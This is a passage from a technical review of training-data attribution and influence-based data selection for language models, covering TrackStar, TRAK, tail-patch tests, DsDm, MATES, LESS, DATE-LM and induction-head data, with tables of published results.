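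Projection adds noise. Even with a fully random projection, two unrelated gradients would typically have a cosine about 1/√65,536, or 0.004, away from zero, and the highest-scoring unrelated passage among 365 million would score nearly six times as much. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses this problem for an earlier method with a similar projection. If a projection keeps k numbers out of d, it can shrink the scores of influential examples in proportion to k/d, while the paper's bound on the scores of unrelated examples shrinks only with the square root of k/d. With too few numbers, the two groups become hard to tell apart. In Chang and colleagues' tests, accuracy levelled off at around 65,536 numbers for the two smaller models but was still rising for the 8B model at the largest number that fit in memory.

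The matrix R corrects for curvature after the projection. It holds the average products of all pairs of entries in the projected gradients, computed separately for each of the 16 groups. When Chang and colleagues estimated R from training passages alone, many of the top results merely imitated the form of the question. They therefore mixed in the gradients of the queries:

R = λ R_queries + (1 − λ) R_training

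Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.99 for C4, which weakens roughly the 1,000 strongest directions that the queries share. Suppose every query gradient has a component of about 3 for the wording of the prompt and about 1 for the particular fact. A passage that matches only the wording, with gradient (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.95 with the query (3, 1), while a passage about the fact, with gradient (0, 1), has a cosine of 0.32. If R divides the first component by 3, the query becomes (1, 1) and both passages have a cosine of 0.71 with it. As a side effect, a passage's score for one query depends on which other queries are in the set. They concede that choosing what to weaken is somewhat subjective.

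Finally, the cosine scales both corrected gradients to unit length, so that passages with very large gradients do not dominate the ranking.

### Reciprocal rank, recall and tail-patch

Chang and colleagues judged the results in two ways. The first is fact tracing, a task that Akyürek and colleagues proposed in 2022. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first text that states the fact, averaged over all queries. If the first such text is at rank 1 for one query, 2 for another and 10 for a third, the mean is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Recall at 10 is the share of queries with at least one such text in the top ten, which is 100% in this example.

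The other measure is the tail-patch test. Chang and colleagues trained the final model for one step on a single retrieved passage, using the pretraining settings, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each query and over all queries. A score of +0.90% means the probability rose by 0.009 on average.

Tail-patch is a continued pretraining test, so it has the limits described above for ORCA. It also gives each passage more influence over a single update than it had in pretraining. The models went through C4 twice in 187,000 steps, so each pretraining step combined about 3,900 passages, whereas a tail-patch step uses only one.

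### Which corrections matter

Chang and colleagues first compared scoring rules by searching a smaller collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from T-REx, a dataset that marks the facts each sentence states. Each fact appears in 2.5 sentences on average. The models were trained on C4, not this collection, so the experiment compares methods but does not trace anything back to the training data. One baseline was Gecko, a Google model that compares texts by meaning.

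| Ranking method | Tail-patch | Reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences marked as stating the fact | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | +0.41% | 0.592 | 0.773 |
| Gecko | +0.31% | 0.620 | 0.794 |
| TRAK | −0.02% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gradient dot product | +0.35% | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| Gradient cosine (ORCA's rule) | +0.65% | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| Cosine, curvature R from training data | +0.85% | 0.290 | 0.399 |
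| Cosine, division by √V | +0.71% | 0.300 | 0.413 |
| Cosine, both corrections | +0.87% | 0.295 | 0.406 |
| TrackStar (both, with query gradients in R) | +0.90% | 0.365 | 0.496 |

All the gradient scores in the table use projected gradients. Scaling the gradients to unit length makes the largest difference, raising the reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266. Dividing by √V and correcting with R improve fact tracing about equally, and using both adds little, probably because both correct for curvature. Mixing the query gradients into R clearly improves fact tracing but barely changes the tail-patch score.

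Scaling gradients to unit length surprisingly improves the tail-patch score, even though the dot product should predict the effect of a plain gradient step better than the cosine does. Chang and colleagues conclude that the scaling must remove noise. Projection is a likely source, because the error it adds to a dot product grows with the length of the gradients, so passages with long gradients get large scores by chance. Adafactor may also help explain the improvement. Its standard form caps the size of each update, and if it did so here, a very long gradient would not have produced a correspondingly long step.

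### Why TRAK failed on the full set

TRAK's near-zero scores are surprising, because it was one of the strongest earlier methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat a neural network as if it were a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Instead of the loss, they take the gradient of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct output. This gradient, after random projection, is φ, and the score is

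score(d, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(d) (1 − p_d)

The matrix Φ stacks the projected gradients of all training examples, so (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ stands in for the inverse curvature. The last factor converts an effect on log-odds into an effect on loss. The full method averages several models trained on random parts of the data and sets small scores to zero. On image classifiers and a fine-tuned BERT, it predicted the results of retraining about as well as methods that need at least 100 times as much computation.

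In earlier fact-tracing tests, each query came with a short list of candidates that always included the right sentences. On lists with 300 distractors per query, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a reciprocal rank of 0.401, close to the 0.42 that Park and colleagues had reported. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, its reciprocal rank fell to 0.001.

Some of this drop comes from the number of candidates. If one unrelated sentence in a thousand outscores the right one, the right one will usually rank first among 300 distractors but around 20,000th among 19.6 million. This would lower the results of any noisy score, yet the cosine still reached 0.266, so TRAK must have had a further problem.

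Chang and colleagues trace it partly to the lack of scaling to unit length and partly to the factor 1 − p. The gradient of the log-odds equals the gradient of log p divided by 1 − p, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. If the model predicts a token with probability 0.999, this division multiplies the token's gradient by 1,000. Multiplying by 1 − p for each token would undo this exactly, but TRAK multiplies the whole passage by 1 minus the average p. In a passage of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.999, that factor is about 0.25. The first token's loss gradient then counts 0.5 times and the second's 250 times, although the model has almost nothing to learn from the second. In a direct comparison, moving the factor from tokens to whole passages lowered the reciprocal rank from 0.122 to 0.001.

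### Results on all of C4

For the search of C4 itself, Chang and colleagues had no labels showing which passages state which facts, so they used an 11-billion-parameter language model to judge this. A manual check found the model wrong on 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.

| Ranking method | Tail-patch | Reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.83% | 0.687 | 0.845 |
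| Gecko | +0.54% | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| Dot product, divided by √V | +0.04% | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Cosine, divided by √V | +1.95% | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| TrackStar | +2.11% | 0.338 | 0.515 |

Using only gradients, TrackStar ranked a passage stating the fact in the top ten out of 365 million for about half the facts. BM25 did so for 85% of the facts by matching words. TrackStar did better on the tail-patch test, where its passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's. The plain dot product failed almost completely, often because it picked long, irrelevant passages.

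The fact-tracing scores probably overstate how well BM25 works. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall drop sharply when the texts are paraphrased. In the experiment on Wikipedia sentences, the labels partly depended on matching the names in the fact, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias towards shared wording. But Gecko, which compares meaning, did just as well as BM25 in that experiment, so word matching alone does not explain the gap between the gradient methods and the others.

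### Stating a fact and moving the model

The main conclusion is that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most increase the model's probability of stating it. Among the Wikipedia sentences, those marked as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while the ones TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90%. With only the top sentence for each query, the increases were 0.89% and 1.90%, respectively. Two other ways of phrasing the prompts gave the same result.

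This comparison is uneven because TrackStar could choose from 19.6 million sentences, using a score designed to find those with a large effect, while only two or three sentences state a typical fact. TrackStar's top choices can easily score higher than the average sentence that states the fact, even if stating the fact is the most useful thing a sentence can do. The experiment therefore shows that many effective sentences do not state the fact, but it does not show that stating it matters little. Comparing the tail-patch scores of TrackStar's results that state the fact with those that don't would help to separate the two claims.

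Park and colleagues had found a similar gap with a stronger test. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on short Wikipedia texts, removed some of the texts, and fine-tuned it again. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on the queried facts by 34%, compared with 12% for removing all the texts marked as stating those facts and 10% for removing the texts BM25 ranked highest. The model could evidently still work out many of the facts from other texts. Errors in the labels may account for some of this, but the model could also combine facts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, or generalise from a pattern, learning from "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" that a person from Korea is Korean. Park and colleagues distinguish fact tracing from "behavior tracing", which looks for the texts that caused an output whether or not they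 support it.

### What the top passages contain

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages for each query by whether they state the fact or mention the names in it. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top passages state the fact, and another 40% mention at least part of one of the names. Several kinds of connection appear among the passages that do not state it:

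- Matching names. The runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage is about a professor called Alemayehu G. Mariam. The second is a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title.
- Common answers. Across all queries, 62% of the top passages contain at least part of the answer. Such passages may simply make "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages, or "New York" to any question about cities.
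- Similar relations. For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.
- Multi-step links. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam.
- Noise. For the query that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertises a podcast about games and comics.

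The matching names suggest how a model might guess when it has learned nothing about a particular person, since a first name is a decent clue to nationality. Partial matches were also more common for rarer facts. But the categories come from string matching, and Chang and colleagues did not remove these passages and retrain to see whether the guesses changed. A passage with the same first name may also rank highly just because the shared token produces a similar gradient.

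Repetition can have a similar effect. The model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", and one of the top passages for that answer repeats the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" many times. TrackStar sums the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, so a large number of weak connections can produce a high score.

The model answered 1,592 of the queries incorrectly, and Chang and colleagues also searched for the sources of those answers. For 28.5% of them, a top passage stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were acceptable, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, whom the dataset lists as a comedian. For the other wrong answers, the search mostly found partial matches, which fits the idea that the model was guessing from fragments.

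### Larger models and longer training

TrackStar's reciprocal rank on the Wikipedia sentences rose with model size and during training. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on texts that state a fact. All three models saw the same data in the same order, so differences in the data cannot explain the trend. However, the two measures remain far apart even for the 8B model, and the comparison covers only three model sizes.

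High scores could also match stated facts more closely in better models because their gradients contain less noise, even if what the models learned from hasn't changed. Ruis and colleagues found the opposite trend in Cohere's models, with factual answers appearing among the top documents less often for the 35B model than for the 7B model. However, the 35B model's questions were more obscure, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

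### Whether tail-patch favours gradient methods

TrackStar's score is close to a prediction of the tail-patch result, because both depend on gradients at the final checkpoint and use the same optimiser statistics. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it could do badly on this test even if it had found the documents from which the model originally learned the fact.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) checked tail-patch against retraining on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). They trained the model on 100 random halves of a Wikipedia dataset, five times each, and measured how well each method's scores predicted the results. Gradient methods and settings that did better on this test also had higher tail-patch scores, so tail-patch seems a reasonable way to compare gradient methods with each other. RepSim deviated most from the trend, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because it compares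 the model's internal representations instead of gradients. Their study did not include BM25 or Gecko, so the size of TrackStar's lead over those two remains uncertain.

TrackStar's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.06 for the gradient dot product and 0.39 for EK-FAC, which does not compress the gradients. When Li and colleagues stored a quarter as many numbers per example, TrackStar's correlation fell to 0.18, and with a sixteenth it fell to 0.13. Even the smallest of these indexes kept about one number for every 1,000 parameters in each layer it covered, whereas TrackStar keeps one for every 122,000 for the 8B model. Larger models may tolerate more compression, but nobody has run this retraining test on an 8B model. Two later studies, by Sindlinger and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, tested TrackStar on smaller problems in which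 they controlled the source of each behaviour, as discussed below.

### Facts the model already knows

Saturation, described above for ORCA, also affects TrackStar. The loss gradient of a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Once p is close to 1 for the token that states a fact, that token contributes little to the passage's gradient, and the other tokens determine the gradient's direction.

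Suppose a passage has one token that states the fact and one unrelated token, and their log-odds gradients have length 1 and are at right angles. If the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, their loss gradients have lengths 0.5 and 0.8, and the cosine between the passage's gradient and the direction of the fact is 0.53. Once the model has learned the fact and gives its token a probability of 0.99, the lengths are 0.01 and 0.8, and the cosine falls to about 0.01.

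Chang and colleagues suspect that this happened with the most common facts. When a fact's names appear together in more than 10,000 passages, fewer of the top passages state the fact or mention the names, even though more such passages exist. For the query that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage is a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Some odd queries in this group, such as "City is located in the following country", may also contribute to the drop.

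The tail-patch test cannot reveal the problem because it has the same weakness. Results for the Wikipedia sentences, split by whether the 8B model knew the answer, suggest that this accounts for part of the main finding:

| Sentences used for the tail-patch step | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as stating the fact | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25's choices | +0.30% | +0.66% |
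| TrackStar's choices | +0.69% | +1.42% |

All the scores are higher for facts that the model gets wrong, because the probability has more room to rise, but the scores for sentences that state the fact increase the most. TrackStar's choices have 2.2 times the effect of those sentences when the model knows the answer, and 1.3 times when it doesn't. The gap is therefore much smaller when the model has yet to learn the fact, as was once true of every fact it now knows.

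Yu and colleagues use log-odds gradients to remove the factor 1 − p, which improved fact tracing in their experiments on fine-tuned models. Chang and colleagues blame essentially the same rescaling for TRAK's failure, so it may not work the same way on a collection of millions of texts.

### Storage and computation

At four bytes each, 65,536 numbers take up 256 kilobytes. For 365 million passages, this adds up to the 87 terabytes that Chang and colleagues report. An average passage has about 440 tokens, or roughly 2 kilobytes of text, so the index is more than 100 times as large as the text it covers.

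Chang and colleagues do not extrapolate to larger corpora. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 94 times as large as C4, so at the same passage length and precision, its index would take up roughly 8,000 terabytes. Using two bytes per number would halve this. Dividing the corpus into longer passages would also save space, but each gradient would then mix more unrelated text.

Li and colleagues reduce the storage further by approximating each small matrix of projected gradients as the product of one column and one row. For a 64 × 64 matrix, this stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096. On OLMo-3-7B, an open model, their index was 20 times smaller than that of LoGra, a method similar to TrackStar, and its tail-patch score was slightly lower (0.50% against 0.55%). The same saving would reduce 8 petabytes to about 400 terabytes. However, they tested the method on 2.2 million fine-tuning examples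 and leave a test at pretraining scale to future work.

Computing the gradients also takes about as much compute as one pass of training over the corpus. For the 8B model, which went through C4 twice, that is about half the compute used in pretraining. Li and colleagues took around 68 hours on one GPU to index the 2.2 million examples for OLMo-3-7B. At that rate, the 34 billion passages in a 15-trillion-token corpus would take about a million GPU-hours.

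*Traceprop* (2026) avoids the extra pass by saving compressed gradients during training, which calculates them anyway. This would also record each passage's gradient at the point when the model learned from it, which an index built after training cannot recover. But it has to be set up before training starts, so it can't be used on a model that has already been trained.

Each index is also specific to one checkpoint. Repeating the test throughout pretraining, as Han and Tsvetkov propose, would therefore mean building a new TrackStar index for every checkpoint, each taking up 87 terabytes for C4.

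## Choosing pretraining data by estimated influence and training on it

Influence scores can also guide the choice of data for a new model. A developer ranks the documents in a corpus by how much each should help with some target tasks, trains a model on the top-ranked ones, and compares it with models trained on random documents or on documents chosen by an ordinary quality filter. If every model gets the same amount of training, the comparison also tests the scores. In one respect this test is more demanding than ORCA's continued pretraining test, which adjusts a finished model over 125 updates, because the selected documents have to produce a good model over billions of tokens.

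### DsDm: predicting loss from the choice of data

For any target task, some set of k training examples gives the lowest loss after training. Finding it directly would take one training run for every possible set. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, approximate the answer with a datamodel, a simple function that predicts a trained model's loss from the list of examples it trained on. Theirs is linear. Apart from a constant, the predicted loss on a query q is

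Σ w(d, q), summed over the examples d in the training set

Each weight is the amount by which an example raises or lowers the loss, regardless of what else is in the set. Averaging the weights over all the target examples gives each candidate one score, and the set with the lowest predicted loss is the k candidates with the lowest scores. Like other summed scores, the prediction doesn't account for overlap between examples.

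Engstrom and colleagues estimated the weights with TRAK rather than by regression, which takes thousands of models trained on random subsets. They trained four 125-million-parameter models, each on about 38% of C4. They then computed a compressed gradient for every passage in C4 with each model and averaged the results. This gave scores for 217 million passages of 1,024 tokens.

TRAK did very badly at tracing facts among 19.6 million sentences, and DsDm's version of TRAK includes the whole-passage factor that Chang and colleagues blamed for the failure. But fact tracing requires the right sentence to rank in the top ten, whereas DsDm selects millions of passages at a time, and even very noisy scores can improve such a selection on average. A successful selection is therefore only weak evidence that any single passage's score is accurate.

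### Results on target tasks and new ones

Engstrom and colleagues first selected data for each of four tasks: LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a story passage), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), Jeopardy trivia, and simple algorithm problems. They used different examples to guide the selection and to test the result, which ORCA did not do. Each test model had 125 million parameters and trained on about 26 billion tokens, repeating the data when the selection was small.

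Training on DsDm's data gave the best results on all four tasks, matching those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the compute. Two other filters choose text that resembles the target: a classifier of the kind used to filter GPT-3's data, and DSIR, which matches the frequencies of short word sequences. They did no better than random data on SQuAD and the algorithm problems, and equalled DsDm only on LAMBADA. A model trained on the passages that DsDm rated worst for SQuAD did much worse than one trained on random passages, although many of the low-rated passages contained questions and answers.

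It is often hard to see why the selected text helps. DsDm's selections for SQuAD include a sofa advertisement that contains a question, and a dictionary entry for "adventurer" that ends in repeated nonsense. Many of its selections for Jeopardy and the algorithm problems look like nonsense throughout.

To improve models more generally, Engstrom and colleagues then selected data for LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy together and tested the models on 15 other benchmarks. The scores still came from the 125-million-parameter models. Averaging the published accuracies gives these results:

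| Training data | Parameters | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.3 billion | 36.3 |
| Classifier for high-quality text | 1.3 billion | 35.6 |
| DSIR | 1.3 billion | 35.2 |
| SemDeDup (removes passages with similar meanings) | 1.3 billion | 36.4 |
| DsDm | 1.3 billion | 38.3 |
| Random, twice the compute | 1.8 billion | 38.3 |

All of the average improvement comes from the six benchmarks on reading comprehension and world knowledge, which resemble two of the target tasks, SQuAD and Jeopardy. Accuracy on the other nine fell by 0.2 points on average. Engstrom and colleagues also found that targeting LAMBADA alone made models worse at world knowledge. The choice of target tasks therefore matters a great deal, but it does not explain the whole advantage, because DSIR and the classifier targeted the same three tasks and failed to beat random data.

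The twofold saving in compute also excludes the compute used for scoring. By the paper's count, scoring took 1.2 billion forward and backward passes through a 125-million-parameter model. By its usual formula for training compute, that is about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, more than four times the 2 × 10²⁰ needed to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. For a single model of that size, training longer on random data would have taken far less compute. If the twofold saving holds, it makes up for the compute used for scoring after about five such runs, or in one run of a model with roughly 3 billion parameters. Engstrom and colleagues make the same general argument, that developers can reuse the scores and that small models take little compute compared with the ones developers normally train.

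### MATES: updating the selection during pretraining

DsDm scores the corpus once. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, argue that a model benefits from different data at different stages, so the selection should change as it learns. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the model on random text for 10,000 steps.
2. Take a sample of documents from outside the training pool. For each one, train the current model for a single step on that document and record how much its loss on LAMBADA falls.
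3. Fine-tune BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters, to predict this number from the document's text.
4. Score the whole corpus with BERT and draw 20% of it at random, favouring documents with high scores.
5. Train on that selection for 10,000 steps, then return to step 2.

Step 2 is essentially a tail-patch test. MATES directly measures the effect of a training step for a small sample, then uses BERT to predict the effect for the rest without computing their gradients.

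Yu, Das and Xiong trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of C4. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks and the total compute for selection and training, in units of 10¹⁹ operations. QuRating is a quality score learned from GPT-3.5's judgements. LESS here ranks documents by the cosine between each document's gradient and LAMBADA's, and it needed too much compute to run for the larger model.

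| Selection method | 410M accuracy (%) | 410M compute | 1B accuracy (%) | 1B compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 6.4 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| DSIR | 44.3 | 6.4 | 46.3 | 17.7 |
| LESS | 44.6 | 246.4 | – | – |
| DsDm | 44.9 | 10.7 | 46.7 | 22.0 |
| QuRating | 45.2 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 37.7 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2 | 7.8 | 47.1 | 19.1 |
| MATES | 45.8 | 8.1 | 47.5 | 20.0 |

MATES beats random data by 1.3 and 1.1 points. The paper lists a standard error of about 1.4 for each average, which overstates the uncertainty because it is the mean of the nine benchmarks' separate errors. If the benchmarks are independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.45, and the gains are roughly twice the standard error of the difference between two models. The lead over SemDeDup, 0.6 and 0.4 points, is much less certain. These errors also cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between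 training runs.

The low result for DsDm is only weak evidence against the original method, because the version in the table used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for selection, roughly a twentieth of what Engstrom and colleagues used, and targeted only LAMBADA.

After 40,000 steps, the regularly updated BERT's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the measured effects. For versions trained on a single checkpoint, the correlation never reached 0.5, and the data they selected produced less accurate models, especially early in training.

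### LESS and the DATE-LM benchmark

Mengzhou Xia and others introduced LESS in 2024 to select instruction data, the example requests and responses used in fine-tuning. Given some examples of a target task, LESS picks the training examples whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity to those of the target examples. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to make this practical, though it still takes considerable compute.

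*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared LESS with other methods by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B for three benchmarks. LESS scored 60.0% on MMLU (exam questions), 59.5% on GSM8K (school maths) and 64.2% on BBH (varied reasoning problems). Three random selections averaged 60.2%, 59.6% and 65.6%. RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations instead of gradients, reached 62.4%, 59.6% and 66.9% with about half the computation of LESS. Gradient-based selection did poorly here even though the setting should suit it, with little data and a clear target.

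DATE-LM also tests the selection of pretraining data. To limit compute, Jiao and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model after 10,000 or 30,000 training steps and trained it for 200 more on data selected from FineWeb, a large web corpus, using LAMBADA as the selection target. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks and the compute relative to random selection.

| Method | After 10,000 steps (%) | After 30,000 steps (%) | Relative compute |
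|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Classifier for educational value | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

A simple classifier that uses neither the model nor the target task ties for the best score in one column of the table and has the best score in the other. The gradient cosine uses eleven times the compute of keyword matching but does no better. All the gains over random data are about a point or less, and the table shows each method at its best sampling temperature. At other temperatures, some selections did worse than random data.

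Jiao and colleagues point out that methods that adapt to the model could gain more over a long training run. MATES cannot update its selection within a 200-step stage, so the benchmark does not test the method's main idea.

The methods rank differently on other DATE-LM tasks. One task is to find the training texts that support a fact, after names in those texts have been swapped, such as Google for Microsoft, so that keyword search loses its advantage. With Llama 3.1 8B, gradient cosine recovered 63% of the supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 31% for BM25. Representation similarity did as well as gradients. Another task is to find unsafe examples in fine-tuning data. LESS's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.63 to 0.37 when the harmless data included refusals of unsafe requests, while WildGuard, a safety classifier, stayed at about 0.82. The gradients seem to depend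 more on the unsafe topic and style than on whether the response is harmful.

### Changing the order or the targets

In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) also used influence scores to order the training data. They trained 84 small models on sets of about 10 million words, including speech to children, dialogue and books. They scored each example by the average cosine similarity between its gradient and those of the other training examples, without a downstream query, so typical text scores high and unusual text scores low.

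The largest reported gain over random order was 12.4 points, for a RoBERTa model that skipped the least influential half of the data in each epoch. But a handcrafted order, from children's speech to books, gained 11.8 points for the same model and dataset. Sorting from high to low influence was not consistently better or worse than sorting from low to high, although reversing the order should matter if the influence scores measured what a model should learn first. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from putting similar examples in the same batch.

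Ke and Fanti (2026), in *Learning What to Predict*, leave the documents and their order alone and change what the model has to predict. Ordinary training treats the actual next token as the only right answer. In their method, a small second model, the designer, can give part of the credit to a few other likely tokens. It adjusts these shares to increase

g(task) · g(text)

where g(task) is the gradient of the loss on some task examples and g(text) is the gradient of the training loss with the adjusted targets. This is the same dot product as in gradient similarity, used here to shape the next step. The main model never trains on the task examples themselves.

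Ke and Fanti continued training Qwen models on mathematical text, using 1,024 GSM8K problems to guide the designer. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 29.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 22.2% after ordinary training for the same time on the same hardware. This result comes from a single run, and larger models gained less. The ordinary run had no access to the 1,024 problems, so part of the gain may come from extra information about the task rather than better use of the text.

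### From small models to larger ones

DsDm works only if data that help a 125-million-parameter model also help a larger one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this by training models of several sizes on ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and four from selection methods. They checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave a 760-million-parameter model a low loss.

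The losses correlated strongly, even for models with 57 million parameters and 175 times less training compute. On some benchmarks, this held even though the small models answered no better than chance. The loss still reflects gradual changes in the probability of the right answer, which low accuracy can hide. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were less reliable for SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering datasets.

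Khaddaj and colleagues also repeated DsDm's selection with scoring models of different sizes. The selected data beat random data in every case, and the benefit began to shrink only when the scoring model used about a quarter of the large model's training compute.

This seems to conflict with the Cohere experiments, where document scores from a 7B and a 35B model had an average correlation of only 0.02. But Khaddaj and colleagues compared whole datasets, which differ far more from each other than two web pages do, and averaging over millions of documents removes most of the noise. Their tests of example-level scores used image classifiers, not language models. A small model can therefore reliably show which kinds of data help a larger one even if it can't reliably show which documents influenced that model. The gap in size was also modest by the standards of current models.

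### Past contribution and future value

None of these experiments shows where an existing model's abilities came from. This is especially clear in DsDm, where each of the four scoring models trained on about 38% of C4 but scored all of it. If the four samples were independent, about 15% of the passages (0.62⁴) were in none of them. Such a passage could still rank at the top and help a new model, even though it had contributed nothing to the scoring models.

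Because of saturation, a document that once mattered greatly can also become useless for further training. In MATES, one Wikipedia passage about American football ranked near the top of 80,000 sampled documents after 20,000 steps, but around 23,000th after 30,000 steps. Some of that fall is probably noise, since an extreme rank is likely to be partly luck, but it shows how quickly estimated value can change.

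Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, formally distinguish past contribution from future value. Past contribution is the leave-one-out effect. Future value is the change that a new data decision would bring. It depends on the current checkpoint, the rest of the data mixture and the remaining training, so a document's value is not fixed.

Training from scratch on selected data comes closer to a retraining test than continued pretraining does, but it still shows only how that data affects the new model. A model trained on random data may have learned the same skills from different documents.

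### Reusable criteria and how to judge them

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should produce more than rankings. A ranking serves only the run for which someone computed it. If researchers can work out what the top documents have in common, such as a way of laying out an argument, they can test that property on other corpora and build a cheap filter that needs no gradients. This requires several kinds of claim, which Matlin and colleagues keep apart:

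| Question | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the data will be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the documents and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions checked against separate evidence | Whether changing the training data has the predicted effect |
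| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that also covers other abilities | Whether the explanation is right, and whether the policy works elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of the model's internal workings | Which data policy is best |

DsDm and MATES mainly address the fourth question. They show that training on selected text can help, but not which property of the text makes it helpful. Matlin and colleagues use a study of toxic text, discussed below, to show how the other questions might be answered.

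They also propose a test in which researchers would compute influence scores on a pool of 10 billion tokens, identify a useful property and turn it into a filter. They would then apply the filter to a separate pool and train models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion selected tokens. Rival models would train on data chosen by methods that need less compute, such as quality classifiers or the text's perplexity under a small model. Every method would have the same total compute budget, including the compute used to discover the property, so the rival methods could use what they saved for more training.

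The new filter would have to beat the best rival on unseen tasks over at least three training runs per method, without lowering other abilities by more than about half a point. If it failed for two target abilities, that would refute the position at that scale. Matlin and colleagues also suggest checking failures against small retrained models and estimates that account for the optimiser, to learn whether the idea was wrong or only the influence scores were inaccurate.

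The proposed accounting is very strict because it counts all the compute used to develop the filter against a single training run. Computing gradients for the whole pool at all ten planned checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model would take about ten times as much compute as training the final model, so the competing methods could train roughly eleven times as long. This test cannot show the benefit of a reusable filter, which is that many later runs can use it without repeating the gradient computation. It would be more informative to report how many runs must use the filter before it saves as much compute as it took to develop.

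### The case for cheaper selectors

The simplest objection is that methods that need less compute provide most of the benefit. SemDeDup, which only removes similar documents, achieved more than half of MATES's gain over random data at both model sizes. DATE-LM's educational classifier matched or beat every influence method in pretraining selection. A developer can also test a filter directly by training small models with and without it, which requires no theory of influence.

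Selection methods that need little compute also fail. In DsDm's experiments, selecting text that resembled books and Wikipedia worked no better than selecting web text at random. Matlin and colleagues cite work in which training on unfiltered text overtook training on filtered text once the model had to repeat the smaller, filtered set too often. Filtering by influence would have the same problem. DsDm and DATE-LM may disagree because of differences in the corpus, the filter or the length of training, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

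Whether attribution is worth the computation depends largely on whether its findings can be reused, and the evidence on reuse is mixed. Khaddaj and colleagues found that data useful for small models were also useful for larger ones. But in MATES, predictors trained at one checkpoint worked less well at others, so a fixed filter may suit only one stage of training. In DsDm, some of the selected passages that helped most appeared to be nonsense. A classifier might learn to recognise such text without anyone understanding why it helps. Attribution would then have produced another black-box filter rather than the explained property that Matlin and colleagues hope for.

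## Removing and repeating the data that forms induction heads

Training a new model on selected data can show that the data help, but not what they change inside the model. Chen, Luo and Pan searched for the pretraining data that form the induction head, a component whose workings researchers already understand. They then reran the relevant stretch of pretraining with those data deleted or duplicated. None of the searches of BERT's, OPT's and Command R's pretraining data included this test.

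### How an induction head works

An attention head is one unit of a transformer's attention layer. For each token, the head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. An induction head uses this to continue repeated text. For any tokens A and B, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head predicts B after the next A. For example, if a passage has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears.

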